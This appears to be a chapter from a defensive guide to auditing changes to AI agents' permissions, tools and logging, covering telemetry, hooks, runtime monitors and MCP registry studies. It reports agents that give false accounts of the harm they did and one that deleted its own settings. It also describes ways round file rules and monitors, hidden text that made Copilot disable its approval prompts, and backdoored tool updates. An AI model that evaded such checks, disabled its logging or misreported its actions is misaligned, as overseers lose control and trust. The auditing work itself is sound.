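The shop could run a small test itself by having two employees classify the same past changes without talking to each other. It should be careful with the result, because most changes are routine and people can agree on those by chance. Suppose each employee rates 100 changes and calls ten of them serious, meaning High or Critical, but they pick the same change only five times:

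| | Second employee: serious | Second employee: not serious |
|---|---|---|
| **First employee: serious** | 5 | 5 |
| **First employee: not serious** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 changes, which sounds good. But if each had chosen ten changes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

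kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The ten disagreements are also worth reading one by one, because if most come from the same test question, the employees can rewrite it and try again with a new set of changes.

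## How changes are recorded and detected

An employee at the shop can classify a change only if she knows about it. The shop can find out by logging each change as it happens, by comparing regular snapshots of the agent's settings with the approved baseline, or by testing what the running agent is allowed to do.

### Logs, snapshots and live tests

A change log records changes as they happen, so it can show that a colleague switched the permission mode at 14:00 and switched it back at 14:05. But it contains only the kinds of change that a developer decided to log, and only those made while the logging software was running.

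A snapshot is a copy of the settings at one moment. Comparing it with the baseline reveals drift, which is any difference that nobody approved or recorded. The comparison doesn't show who made the change, and it misses anything that someone reversed between two snapshots. If a change starts at a random time and lasts d minutes, and the shop takes a snapshot every T minutes, the chance of catching it is d/T when d is less than T. A permission that is open for five minutes has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in a daily snapshot and 8% in an hourly one. The agent that briefly switched off branch protection probably left it off for less than five minutes.

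A live test makes a request and checks whether the system allows it. For example, after the database administrator withdraws the agent's access to the payment table, a tester could use the agent's account to request one row and check that the database returns an error. This is the only method that checks effective permissions directly, but it covers only the requests that someone thinks to try. Some requests, such as deleting the production database, are too dangerous to try on a live system.

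A live test also has to bypass the model. If a tester asks the support agent to read the payment table and it refuses, the refusal may come from the model, and the agent's account may still have access.

| Change | Change log | Snapshot of the shop's settings | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: email tool | Yes, if the harness logs new connections | Yes | Yes |
| B: ticket server | Only in the outside firm's records | Only new definitions, if the snapshot includes them | Only if a test call reaches the change |
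| C: automatic mode | Yes, if the harness logs mode changes | Only a new default | Yes, in the session where it happened |
| D: log address | Yes, but the entry may go to the new address | Yes | Yes: send a test event and see where it arrives |
| E: payment table | In the database's own log | Only if the snapshot includes the database's permissions | Yes |

The shop can also check its snapshots against its log. If a snapshot differs from the baseline and the log has no matching entry, either someone bypassed the log or the log doesn't cover that kind of change.

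### What a record should contain

An entry that says only "permission mode changed" isn't much use to a reviewer. A better one might look like this:

    time:       2 December 2026, 14:00:07 UTC
    item:       support agent, permission mode
    old value:  default
    new value:  automatic
    initiator:  Anna, by keyboard shortcut
    approver:   none
    hash:       (a short string calculated from this record)

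The reviewer needs the old value to tell whether the change expanded what the agent can do, and to restore that value if necessary. The record has separate fields for initiator and approver because the same name in both means that nobody else looked at the change. The exact time of the change shows which actions came afterwards and what the agent had already read. If an edit takes effect later than it was made, as an edit to the agent's saved notes can, the record needs both times.

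A hash of the changed item is useful when the item is too long to copy into the record, such as an instruction file. It identifies the exact version that someone approved. Hashes can also protect the log itself if each one covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

hash(n) = H(record n, hash(n − 1)),

where H is the hash function. If someone alters record 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. But a person who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every hash, so the shop has to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere that person can't reach. The chain also can't reveal a change that nobody recorded.

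### Change events in Claude Code

Telemetry is the stream of records that a running system sends out about itself. Claude Code can send telemetry to a server that the company chooses, using a common format called OpenTelemetry, but only after someone turns this on. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic describes six events that help to detect changes:

| Event | When Claude Code sends it | What it includes | What it leaves out |
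|---|---|---|---|
| `permission_mode_changed` | When the mode changes | Old mode, new mode and usually the trigger | Any approver |
| `mcp_server_connection` | When a tool server connects, disconnects or fails to connect | The type of connection and the level of the settings that define it | The server's tools; its name, unless detailed logging is on |
| `plugin_installed` | After an installation | Whether the plugin came from an official catalogue | The name and version of other publishers' plugins, unless detailed logging is on |
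| `plugin_loaded` | At the start of a session, for each active plugin | Whether it adds hooks or tool servers, and how it came to be active | The plugin's contents |
| `hook_registered` | At the start of a session, for each hook | The hook's type, its source and the point where it runs | The command it runs |
| `managed_settings_resolved` | At the start of a session, and when the organisation's settings change | Where the settings came from | The settings themselves, unless someone opts in |

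The mode event comes closest to a complete record. It would capture the switch to automatic mode (change C) even if a colleague made it with a keystroke and no settings file changed. Events usually include the user's email address, but if the company connects with a plain access key or through another cloud provider, they identify only the installation and the session unless the company adds the user's name itself.

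The plugin and hook events sent at the start of a session list the current plugins and hooks. To find a new hook, the company has to compare the latest list with an earlier one, which Anthropic leaves to the company's own software. The lists can also look the same after a change. The hash in the plugin event is computed from the plugin's name and catalogue, so it stays the same when the version changes. Someone could also replace a hook's script with one that approves every call, and the hook event wouldn't change.

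The managed settings event has an optional digest, which is a hash of all the settings that the organisation imposes. Claude Code puts the settings in a standard order before hashing them, so two machines with the same digest have the same policy. An administrator could find machines with an outdated policy by comparing digests, without reading any settings. Anthropic makes the digest optional because someone could work out a short policy by hashing guesses until one matched.

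The same option adds a copy of the settings with most of the text removed. For example, a rule against reading a particular folder appears without the folder's name. If an administrator changed which folder the rule names, the digest would change but this copy would not. Neither the copy nor the digest covers user or project rules, so two machines with the same digest can have different effective permissions.

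#### A lasting permission inside an action record

When a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule, but no event contains that rule. The `tool_decision` event for that tool call records the choice as `user_permanent` in its decision source field. With detailed logging on, the event also includes the approved command, but the rule may cover much more than that command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt from OpenAI's Codex that asks about a script for editing one file. The user can answer by permanently approving `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file.

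In a terminal session, later calls that the saved rule allows have the source `config`. Calls that the permission mode, the classifier or the organisation's policy allowed have the same source, so a reviewer can't tell which calls depended on the saved rule. In sessions that another program runs, every later call that matches the rule is also marked `user_permanent`, so counting these values would overstate how many rules users had saved.

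#### No hash of the tool definitions

The connection event doesn't list the server's tools or include a hash of their definitions. If the outside firm updates the ticket server (change B), the shop may see nothing if the connection stays open. Otherwise, it may see the server disconnect and reconnect, which looks the same as a brief network fault.

The company can get the tool definitions by recording the full requests that Claude Code sends to the model. But those requests also include the entire conversation, so with the support agent, the company would be copying every customer's messages into the logging system to find out whether a tool description had changed.

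#### An event that came and went

Anthropic documents a separate `safety_event` for Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311. It could show which settings file a rule came from, and whether a user had approved one call or the rest of the session. Claude Code stopped sending it in version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it. The remaining `tool_decision` event shows that Claude Code refused a call, but not always which check refused it.

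If a company had built an alarm on this event, a routine update would have disabled the alarm without producing an error. Someone should therefore trigger each alarm on purpose after every update, because a broken alarm is otherwise hard to tell from one that has had nothing to report.

### Hooks that react to changes

Claude Code can also run a company's own script when a configuration file changes during a session. The hook for this, `ConfigChange`, covers settings files, skill files and the organisation's policy files on that machine. Anthropic's example records the time, the type of settings and the file's location in an audit log.

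According to Anthropic's reference for hooks, the script can also block some changes, but it has several limits:

- The script receives the file's location and not the old and new values. To compare them, it needs its own copy of the earlier version.
- It can't block changes to the organisation's policy, and it doesn't run at all when that policy arrives from Anthropic's servers.
- Blocking stops the new settings from applying to the running session. It doesn't restore the file, so the edit would presumably take effect in the next session.
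- Neither the user nor the model sees a message about a blocked change. Claude Code only writes a line to its debug log.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so an employee who reacts quickly may still find the old version. A company that wants a reliable history would do better to copy each version to another machine.

Other hooks cover changes that `ConfigChange` misses. `FileChanged` watches any file the company names, whichever program edits it, so the shop could use it to monitor the support agent's instructions, though it can't block edits. `PreModelSwitch` can stop a user from changing the model, but it doesn't run when Claude Code switches models automatically. `DirectoryAdded` runs when a user gives the agent another folder with a command during a session, but not when the user adds the same folder through the permissions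 menu. A company that relied on this hook would therefore miss some expansions of the agent's access.

### Records from other agent products

In June 2026, Anthropic listed five events for Cowork, its agent for office work: a user's prompt, a tool's result, a permission decision, a request to the model and a failed request. None of them records a change to the agent's settings. A company using these events could infer that a tool had been added only when the tool's first result appeared, after the agent had already used it.

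Cline, a coding agent, sorts its telemetry events into eight categories, including tasks, hooks and the user interface. Selecting a different model produces an event. To protect privacy, Cline hashes file paths and commands before sending them. This is sensible if the recipients have no right to see a developer's work, but it means an investigator can't read from the log which command the agent ran.

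Microsoft logs many administrative changes by default. In *MC1169075* (2025), Microsoft announces that its audit log will record when administrators deploy Copilot agents, update them or change their settings. Microsoft also publishes a list of audited events for Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, and notes that one action can produce several events. Counting events would therefore overstate the number of changes.

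A published list of audit events doesn't guarantee that those events will appear in the log. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, created a Copilot Studio agent, changed its authentication and monitoring settings, then published and shared it. The audit log showed two kinds of event after 30 minutes and nothing more after the usual 24-hour delay. Four documented kinds were missing. Datadog contrasts this with Microsoft's statement that this logging is on by default for every customer. Microsoft may have fixed the problem since, but any customer can repeat the test in an afternoon by making one change of each kind and checking the log for it.

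Amazon Web Services (AWS) logs changes to its AgentCore Gateway separately from agents' requests. The gateway gives agents access to tools, each behind what AWS calls a target. By default, AWS records whenever someone creates, updates or deletes a gateway or target, and keeps these records for 90 days in a history that nobody can edit. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* says customers have to turn on logging for agents' requests and pay extra for it.

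Amazon's default suits someone who wants to monitor changes, but an event's name may not show what changed. AWS's *UpdateGatewayTarget* describes one operation that can either replace a target's credentials or correct its description. A reviewer filtering by event name would see the same entry for both. The 90-day limit is also short for permissions that may go unused for months, so a company needs to set up a longer record before it has a reason to investigate.

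### Saved settings and effective permissions

All these logs and snapshots describe what someone set. The running system may do something else.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. In 147 of them, a failure or limit of the harness's own safeguards played a part. Some users reported that the harness did not enforce a rule against reading certain files, or ran shell commands without asking in a mode that required approval. Others reported that the harness kept asking for approval after they had approved a command or turned prompts off altogether.

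Several reports describe users who switched off more of a harness's protection to get their work done because it asked for approval too often. A fault that narrows the effective permissions can therefore lead someone to widen the saved ones.

These reports don't show how often settings fail, because people rarely post about a rule that worked. Some users may have misread the documentation, and developers have probably fixed many of the bugs. But the reports come from many products, so a company shouldn't assume that a rule is in force just because it's saved in the file.

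Of the 147 reports of failed or limited safeguards, 77 involve a loophole in which the rule works as written. For example, the harness blocks its file-reading tool from opening a file, but the agent reads the same file with a shell command. A live test therefore needs to try several routes to the same result. The shop could put an invented password in a forbidden folder and try to read it with the file tool, a shell command and a short script. If any of them succeeds, the rule doesn't protect the folder.

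A policy can also exist without being enforced. Amazon's gateway has a LOG_ONLY mode that checks each request against the policy and records violations but refuses nothing (Kanno, 2025, *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*). This is useful for testing a new policy. But a snapshot of only the policy's text would look the same whether or not the policy was enforced, so the shop has to record the mode as well and treat a switch to LOG_ONLY as a widening of the agent's permissions.

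Zhong and colleagues propose checking files at a lower level with YoloFS, a system that sits between the agent and the real file system. It applies rules to files instead of commands, so the same rule applies however the agent reaches a file. By default, it also takes a snapshot after each command, and it holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. If a script edits a settings file, the edit appears in the list of changes for review even if the command didn't name the file.

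Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. YoloFS covers only files, so it wouldn't detect a new permission in a remote database or a different permission mode in a running session.

### Rules about the order of events

Some problems are visible only in a sequence. A changed tool definition may be fine, and so may a call to the tool, but a call after the change and before anyone has reviewed it is not. Runtime verification is a method for checking such rules while a program runs. For a tool t, the rule is:

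always: call(t) → (no change(t) since approval(t))

In words, whenever the agent calls a tool, someone must have approved the tool at some earlier point, and its definition must not have changed after that approval. The software that checks this, called a monitor, needs to remember only one yes-or-no value per tool. An approval sets it to yes and a change sets it to no:

| Step | Event | Approved since the last change? | Result |
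|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employee approves `get_ticket` | Yes | |
| 2 | The agent calls it | Yes | Allowed |
| 3 | Its definition changes | No | |
| 4 | The agent calls it | No | Refused |
| 5 | An employee approves the new definition | Yes | |
| 6 | The agent calls it | Yes | Allowed |

The approval at step 5 has to include the hash of the definition the employee read. Otherwise, if the definition changed again while she was reading, her approval would cover a version she had never seen.

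*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) examines when monitors like this work. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, collects events from agents and tool servers and passes each monitor the parts it needs. He shows that if two histories look identical to a monitor but require different answers, the monitor can't be right about both. For example, Claude Code's connection event looks the same whether or not the ticket server's definitions have changed, so nobody could enforce the rule above with that event alone.

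Ferrando demonstrated this with a workflow in which an agent may send out a report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident. A second monitor checked the report's destination and looked for secrets. He ran seven scripted sequences under three conditions:

| What the approval monitor could see | Unsafe reports sent, out of 6 | Safe reports blocked, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant events, with the incident's identity | 0 | 0 |
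| The same events, without the identity | 1 | 0 |
| Only events from the tool server | 0 | 2 |

Without the incident's identity, the monitor counted approval of one incident as approval of another. A monitor of tool changes would have the same fault if it didn't record which tool each approval was for. When the monitor received only the tool server's events, it received no approvals and blocked everything. The sequences were scripted and the sample was tiny, so the table illustrates how a monitor can fail but doesn't show how often real agents would break the rule.

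Ferrando also separates an attempt from its effect. The log should record that the agent attempted a forbidden call at step 4, but the monitor should still check whether each new call is acceptable given what has happened so far. If it treats the rule as permanently broken after step 4, it will also refuse the legitimate call at step 6.

To prevent a forbidden call, the monitor has to do more than detect it. Ferrando proves that the completed actions will always obey the rule if four conditions hold:

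- Every action passes through the monitor.
- The monitor handles decisions and actions one at a time, so its history is up to date.
- It rejects every action that would break the rule.
- If it rejects an action, or fails, the action doesn't run.

A program that reads Claude Code's telemetry can only raise an alarm, because the call may have finished before the event arrives. A hook that runs before each tool call can block it, provided the hook has the tool's current definition. This is hard to ensure for a remote tool, because the outside firm that runs it can deploy new code between the check and the call.

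The checks add little delay. In Ferrando's measurements, one monitor raised the time for a guarded tool call from 0.30 to 0.57 milliseconds, and eight raised it to 1.17. These monitors returned results immediately. A realistic monitor would take longer, but usually far less time than a call to a language model.

### Protecting the log from the agent

An agent that can edit its logging settings can stop its later actions from being recorded, even by accident. Zhong and colleagues include a case in which an agent corrupted a settings file while installing a tool server, then deleted the file along with every saved connection. An agent that broke its logging in the same way would leave no record of the accident. Attackers have a stronger reason to reach these files. In another case, hidden text could make GitHub Copilot edit a settings file and turn off its own approval prompts.

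The agent's own account can't replace the log. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, it admitted the problem in only 21%, carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, and gave a false account in 11%.

Claude Code partly protects its telemetry. A project's settings file can't turn telemetry on or choose where it goes. If an administrator sets the main address in the organisation's settings, Claude Code removes any other address a developer has set. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could still redirect the events alone by setting a separate address for them.

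A project's file can still turn telemetry off unless the organisation also sets the variable that selects how Claude Code exports each kind of data. An administrator who has already locked the address could easily forget to do this. A project's settings can also disable the hooks in a user's own settings, including one that records configuration changes, but hooks in the organisation's settings keep running.

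The shop should therefore send its records to another machine immediately, using an account that can add entries but can't edit or delete them. When an employee moves the logs to a new address (change D), the system should record the move at the old address before switching. Otherwise the person reading the old log sees only that the entries stop.

She also needs an alarm for missing records. Records can stop arriving because nobody is using the agent or because of a technical problem. In Claude Code, a faulty script for logging in to the telemetry server stops all exports. In Cowork, if the server's address isn't on the list of permitted sites, the system discards the records without a warning. Claude Code sends its session counts separately from its events, so she can check one against the other. If the count shows 40 sessions and the event log contains 38, someone should find out what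 happened to the other two.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

Zorz reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers which found that only 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, although 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems. At least 35% of respondents therefore believe they have this visibility but can't trace everything their agents do.

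About a quarter of respondents said that an AI system had connected to another system without security approval in the past year. Such a connection is both a change event and an incident. Similar shares reported that an AI had accessed data it shouldn't have seen, and that one had taken actions nobody had approved. An organisation with poor records would miss some of these cases, so the true shares could be higher.

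The commentary on the results comes from an executive at Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems and so benefits from concern about what agents can reach. The answers are also the respondents' own judgements, and the Copilot Studio test shows how a careful administrator could wrongly believe that a change was being logged.

The survey covered agents' actions rather than changes to the agents, so an organisation in the 49% could have no record of who gave an agent its permissions. Another organisation could log every change to a gateway but have request logging switched off. A survey about changes would need more specific questions, such as whether the organisation could list every permission its agents gained last month and say who approved each one.

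## How often changes occur and which ones to check

If the shop records every change, someone still has to decide which records to read. That decision depends on how many changes there are and how many are dangerous. Nobody seems to have published these counts for companies' own settings, but researchers have counted changes to tool servers, because developers list those servers publicly.

The official MCP Registry is a catalogue from which users can install tool servers by name. Each entry gives the server's name, a version number and a description of up to 100 characters. Most also list a package to install or the web address of a running copy. In 2026, two researchers measured how often these entries change.

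### Changes between versions

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, copied the whole registry in August 2026. The copy contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, and sorted the changes into three types:

- **Additive:** the new version offers another package or address alongside the old ones.
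- **Breaking:** the new version withdraws a package or address.
- **Silent:** the identifiers stay the same, but their meaning or destination changes.

Of these servers, 51.1% had changed what they advertised at least once. Silent changes affected 40.6%, additive ones 21.0% and breaking ones 15.7%, and one server could have all three. The most common kinds were:

| Change | Type | Share of the 8,900 servers |
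|---|---|---|
| Different description | Silent | 36.4% |
| New package | Additive | 11.1% |
| New remote address | Additive | 10.4% |
| Package withdrawn | Breaking | 9.4% |
| Remote address withdrawn | Breaking | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | Silent | 4.2% |

The term "silent" sounds more alarming than it should, because every change in this comparison came with a new version number, and any edit to a description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake.

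Host moves deserve more attention because an agent's requests could end up with another operator. In 370 cases, a server kept its name while its remote address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but the registry doesn't show which. There were only 441 host moves across 37,160 pairs of versions, so asking users to reapprove each one, as Kraishan recommends, would take them little time.

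### Silent changes and security weaknesses

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. Among the servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. For example, if a hypothetical 10% of the servers without silent changes had a serious finding (odds of 1 to 9), about 25% of those with a silent change would have one (odds of about 1 to 3).

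This association doesn't show that silent changes make servers dangerous. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance leads to both silent changes and security findings. Larger and older projects also had more findings, and the odds ratio doesn't adjust for size or age. Most of the serious findings were about servers that might accept requests from anyone on the network, which is bad practice but not evidence of an attack.

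The scanner was also often wrong. One person checked 294 of its findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and judged 165 correct, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for loosely specified library versions to 0.17 for code that might let an attacker run commands. Some classes are much more common than others, and weighting each class by the number of servers it affected gives an overall precision of about 0.68. Only one person rated the findings, so it is unknown how often a second rater would have agreed.

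### How fast entries change

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the same registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 snapshots covering 19,099 servers. For each server, Bharti stored one hash of the whole entry and another of its description.

In a 30-day period, 11.9% of the servers already listed at the start changed their entry at least once. The figures for three non-overlapping periods were 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Only 3.3% of the servers changed their description.

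On a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. Someone who knew only this daily rate might estimate the monthly figure by compounding it:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.358, or 35.8%.

This is three times too high because the formula treats every server as equally likely to change each day. Suppose 2 servers out of 100 change every day and the other 98 never do. Compounding the 2% daily rate over 30 days predicts that 45% of servers will have changed, but the true figure is still 2%. Changes in the registry are also concentrated in a few servers, though less extremely. About 75% of servers never changed during the study, while the 5% that changed most often produced 61% of the changes.

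New servers change most often. In the group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from about 20 changes per 1,000 servers per day in the first week to 7 in the tenth. Kraishan similarly found that half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, probably because developers were correcting mistakes.

### Why one study reports 51% and the other 12%

The two headline figures answer different questions:

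| | Kraishan's census | Bharti's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 11 months of past versions | 89 days |
| What counts as a change | A different description, package or remote address | Any difference in the entry, apparently including the version number |
| Servers counted | Those with at least two versions | Those already listed when a 30-day period began |
| Result | 51.1% had ever changed | 11.9% changed within 30 days |

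Kraishan left out servers with only one version because they had had no chance to change. Including all 21,643 servers lowers the share that had ever changed to 21%. Bharti's data give about 25% over the full 89 days. The two figures are similar partly by coincidence, since Bharti covered a shorter period but seems to have counted more kinds of change.

*MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* (Lane, 2026) found that 59.5% of servers had published only once, which agrees with Kraishan's data. *MCP Registry Census* (Sinha, 2026) shows how much results depend on whether versions or servers are counted. In its data, 74.6% of descriptions look like duplicates when every version is counted separately, but only 3.6% do when each server is counted once.

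Host moves also look rarer over a shorter period. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) followed 1,000 randomly chosen remote entries from 24 October to 24 November. At the end, 984 listed the same address, six listed a different one, one listed no suitable address and nine had left the registry. Six in 1,000 per month is plausible given the 4.2% over up to 11 months. But six is a small number, three of the six changes came from one publisher, and a new address can still be on the same host.

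By October the registry had nearly 50,000 entries, about twice as many as in late August. Since new servers change more often, the summer's rates may already be too low for the registry as a whole.

### Neither study observed the live tool definitions

Both researchers compared registry entries, which don't contain the tool definitions that a model reads. The firm that runs the shop's ticket server could rewrite every tool description without changing the server's registry entry, and Bharti would then have counted the server among the 75% that never changed.

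A server's behavior can change even when its listing doesn't. In the same month, Wang and colleagues found that 27 of 422 servers that had answered only the old version of the protocol began to answer the new one as well, most of them at the same listed address. Seventeen of the 27 had rejected the request for the new version in October, so some may have supported it all along.

Liu and colleagues compared tool definitions across published packages and found that the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and added tools. They also checked 1,869 hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. Changes that don't appear in the definitions are even harder to count. Chen and colleagues found tools whose behaviour changed while the version stayed the same, and *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports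 that pinned servers downloaded new dependencies in tests by the security company Corelight.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) comes closest to measuring changes in live tool definitions. It describes software that fetched a server's tool list twice in one session and looked for unannounced differences. It reports this class of problem on 47 of 414 servers, but the class also includes hidden instructions in descriptions, so the figure isn't a rate of change. Following servers for longer would have been difficult, because 193 of 464 were unreachable three days after an earlier scan.

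### Which servers to check again

An auditor who has checked 19,000 entries can't reread them all every day. It seems sensible to start with the servers that changed most often in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes in the first part of the data, then checking which changed later.

Re-auditing the top 5% of ranked servers caught only about 20% of the known servers whose description changed. It caught about 10% of all servers whose description changed, because roughly half of those were new and therefore unranked.

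Past changes do help to predict later ones. In Bharti's data, 13.8% of servers that had rewritten their description did so again in the second half of the study, compared with 2.8% of the others. But only 5% of servers had any such history. Out of 1,000 servers:

- 50 have rewritten their description before, and about 7 of them will do so again;
- 950 have not, and about 27 of them will do so for the first time.

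Checking the first group therefore catches 7 of 34 changes, or about 20%. The two rates come from the oldest servers, so the close match with the measured result is partly luck. Once the auditor has checked these 50 servers, the ranking doesn't help decide which to check next.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes. This happened about 39 times a day in the last month of the data, which is a manageable workload. The first version of the paper gave a figure of 20 a day because it left out new servers and counted repeated changes only once. Bharti would also add a sweep, a recheck of every entry at a fixed interval. For this registry, a weekly sweep would take about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one 630.

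The sweep is useful because the hash check may miss edits. Bharti's own scanner had this kind of failure in July, when 747 of its 18,543 verdicts applied to descriptions that publishers no longer used. About half of these verdicts were already out of date when issued, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Bharti sells the scanner, so has an interest in frequent checks, but has released data that others can use to recalculate the main results.

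The shop has perhaps ten tool servers, so it doesn't need to rank them. It can read every tool definition whose hash has changed and test each server with a few calls once a month. If several changes arrive together, their severity levels are a better guide to which to check first than the servers' histories. Popularity isn't a good guide either, because Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of findings.

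### How many alerts would be real

Reading every change works for ten servers. A large company would probably use a detector to flag suspicious changes, and even a good detector could produce mostly false alerts.

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 95% of malicious changes and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 changes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
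|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious changes | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless changes | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The detector raises 5,090 alerts, of which 95 are real. That is 1.9%, or about one in 54. In general, if p is the share of changes that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless changes that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

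The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on p, the fraction of changes that are malicious, which nobody has measured. It would be 16% if 1 change in 100 were malicious, but only 0.2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

Kraishan's scanner had much higher precision because it looked for weaknesses, which are far more common than attacks. Published precision also depends on how researchers treat cases they can't settle. Counting these as false or unconfirmed can make a scanner look less precise than it is. Kraishan's rater counted undecidable findings as false, and *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a study of 10,121 tool servers, counts a report as unconfirmed if the software needed to test it won't run.

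Whether 1.9% is tolerable depends on the number of changes. With 39 changes a day, as in Bharti's data, this detector would raise about two alerts a day, which one person could check. With 10,000 changes a day, it would raise about 500.

#### Adding context to an alert

A person who gets an alert would want to know whether the change was planned. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's guide without measurements, suggests checking the server's version number. If a tool's description and the server's version both change, the update goes into a queue for re-approval. If only the description changes, someone gets an alert. A company could apply the same rule using change tickets, its own records of planned work.

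Suppose 90% of harmless changes have a matching version release or ticket, and the detector raises an alert only for changes without one. The effect depends on how many malicious changes also have a match:

| Rule | Alerts | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 5,090 | 95 | 1.9% |
| Alert only without a match; 20% of malicious changes have one | 576 | 76 | 13% |
| Alert only without a match; 90% of malicious changes have one | 509 | 9 or 10 | 1.9% |

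In the second row, the alerts are about seven times as likely to be real, but 19 malicious changes that the detector would have flagged are now in the queue, which someone also has to read. In the third row, the match is unrelated to whether a change is malicious, so the company gets fewer alerts only by missing most of the attacks.

The case in the third row is a serious possibility for version numbers, since an attacker who controls a package can publish a new version at any time. The attacker can't easily create a ticket in the shop's own system, but an employee's ticket to "update the email server" will match a malicious release as well as a good one. A ticket is strong evidence only if its author knew what the new version did.

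The guide advises against running the rule on servers that developers are still building, because descriptions there change all day and the frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore the alerts.

### Confirmed malicious changes

The clearest case is still postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied its users' emails. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, traced it to one line added in version 1.0.16, after 15 clean versions. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, but this figure includes the harmless versions and may count the same user more than once, so it isn't the number of victims.

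*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes another case, in which Cursor's marketplace offered tampered copies of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a connection that would give an outsider access. An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's own channels were safe. The tampered copies had ordinary version numbers, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so a rule that trusted any change with a new version number would have let them through.

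Attackers have used the same method with skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes research by Zenity Labs, which found that attackers had cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

These cases show that malicious updates happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar updates went unnoticed. Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions it recovered from the code of 14,353 servers, but it looked only for obvious wording. It also would not have flagged the extra line in postmark-mcp, which was in the code rather than in a tool description. No one has reported checking whether the 370 servers that moved to a new host still belonged to the same people.

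### Missing data on permissions and settings

No published study appears to measure how often companies change their agents' permission rules, modes, credentials or instructions, how many of those changes widen what the agents can do, or how many were approved. Outsiders can copy a public registry, but they can't see a company's settings, and companies have little reason to publish them.

The shop could collect some of this itself. For a month, an employee could record the kind and direction of each change, whether anyone approved it and how long it took to review. That would show how much work it takes to read every change and which kinds nobody reviews.

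Checking a few hundred changes isn't enough to show that malicious ones are very rare. Suppose a reviewer carefully checks 300 changes and finds nothing wrong. If 1 change in 100 were malicious, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so she could fairly confidently rule out a rate that high. To rule out 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, she would have to check about 3,000 changes, which could take a small company years. Companies could reach that number sooner by pooling their counts, provided they used the same definitions.

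## Who must approve a change, and when it calls for a new assessment

Someone who approves a change authorises every later action that the change makes possible, including actions prompted by tickets that customers haven't written yet. Approving a single database query is narrower, because the member of staff at the shop can see which customer the support agent will look up, and her approval ends once the query has run.

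An employee who answers tickets can approve an agent's lookup if she knows that it fits the ticket in front of her, but to approve a change to the agent, she has to know what else it can do, who can influence it and how long the change will last. She may also lack the authority to approve the change. She can reasonably approve a single lookup, but whoever is responsible for the customer data should decide whether lookups still need approval.

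### "Don't ask again"

A user who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" approves the current command and also saves a rule that allows later ones. The prompt shows one command and appears while the user is waiting for it to run, so it looks like a question about that command alone. But the saved rule can cover commands the user has never seen. For example, when someone was approving a single edit, Codex offered an option that would let it edit any file.

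Many people accept such offers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand to allow shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule, but either way, about half or more of those who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly free use of the shell.

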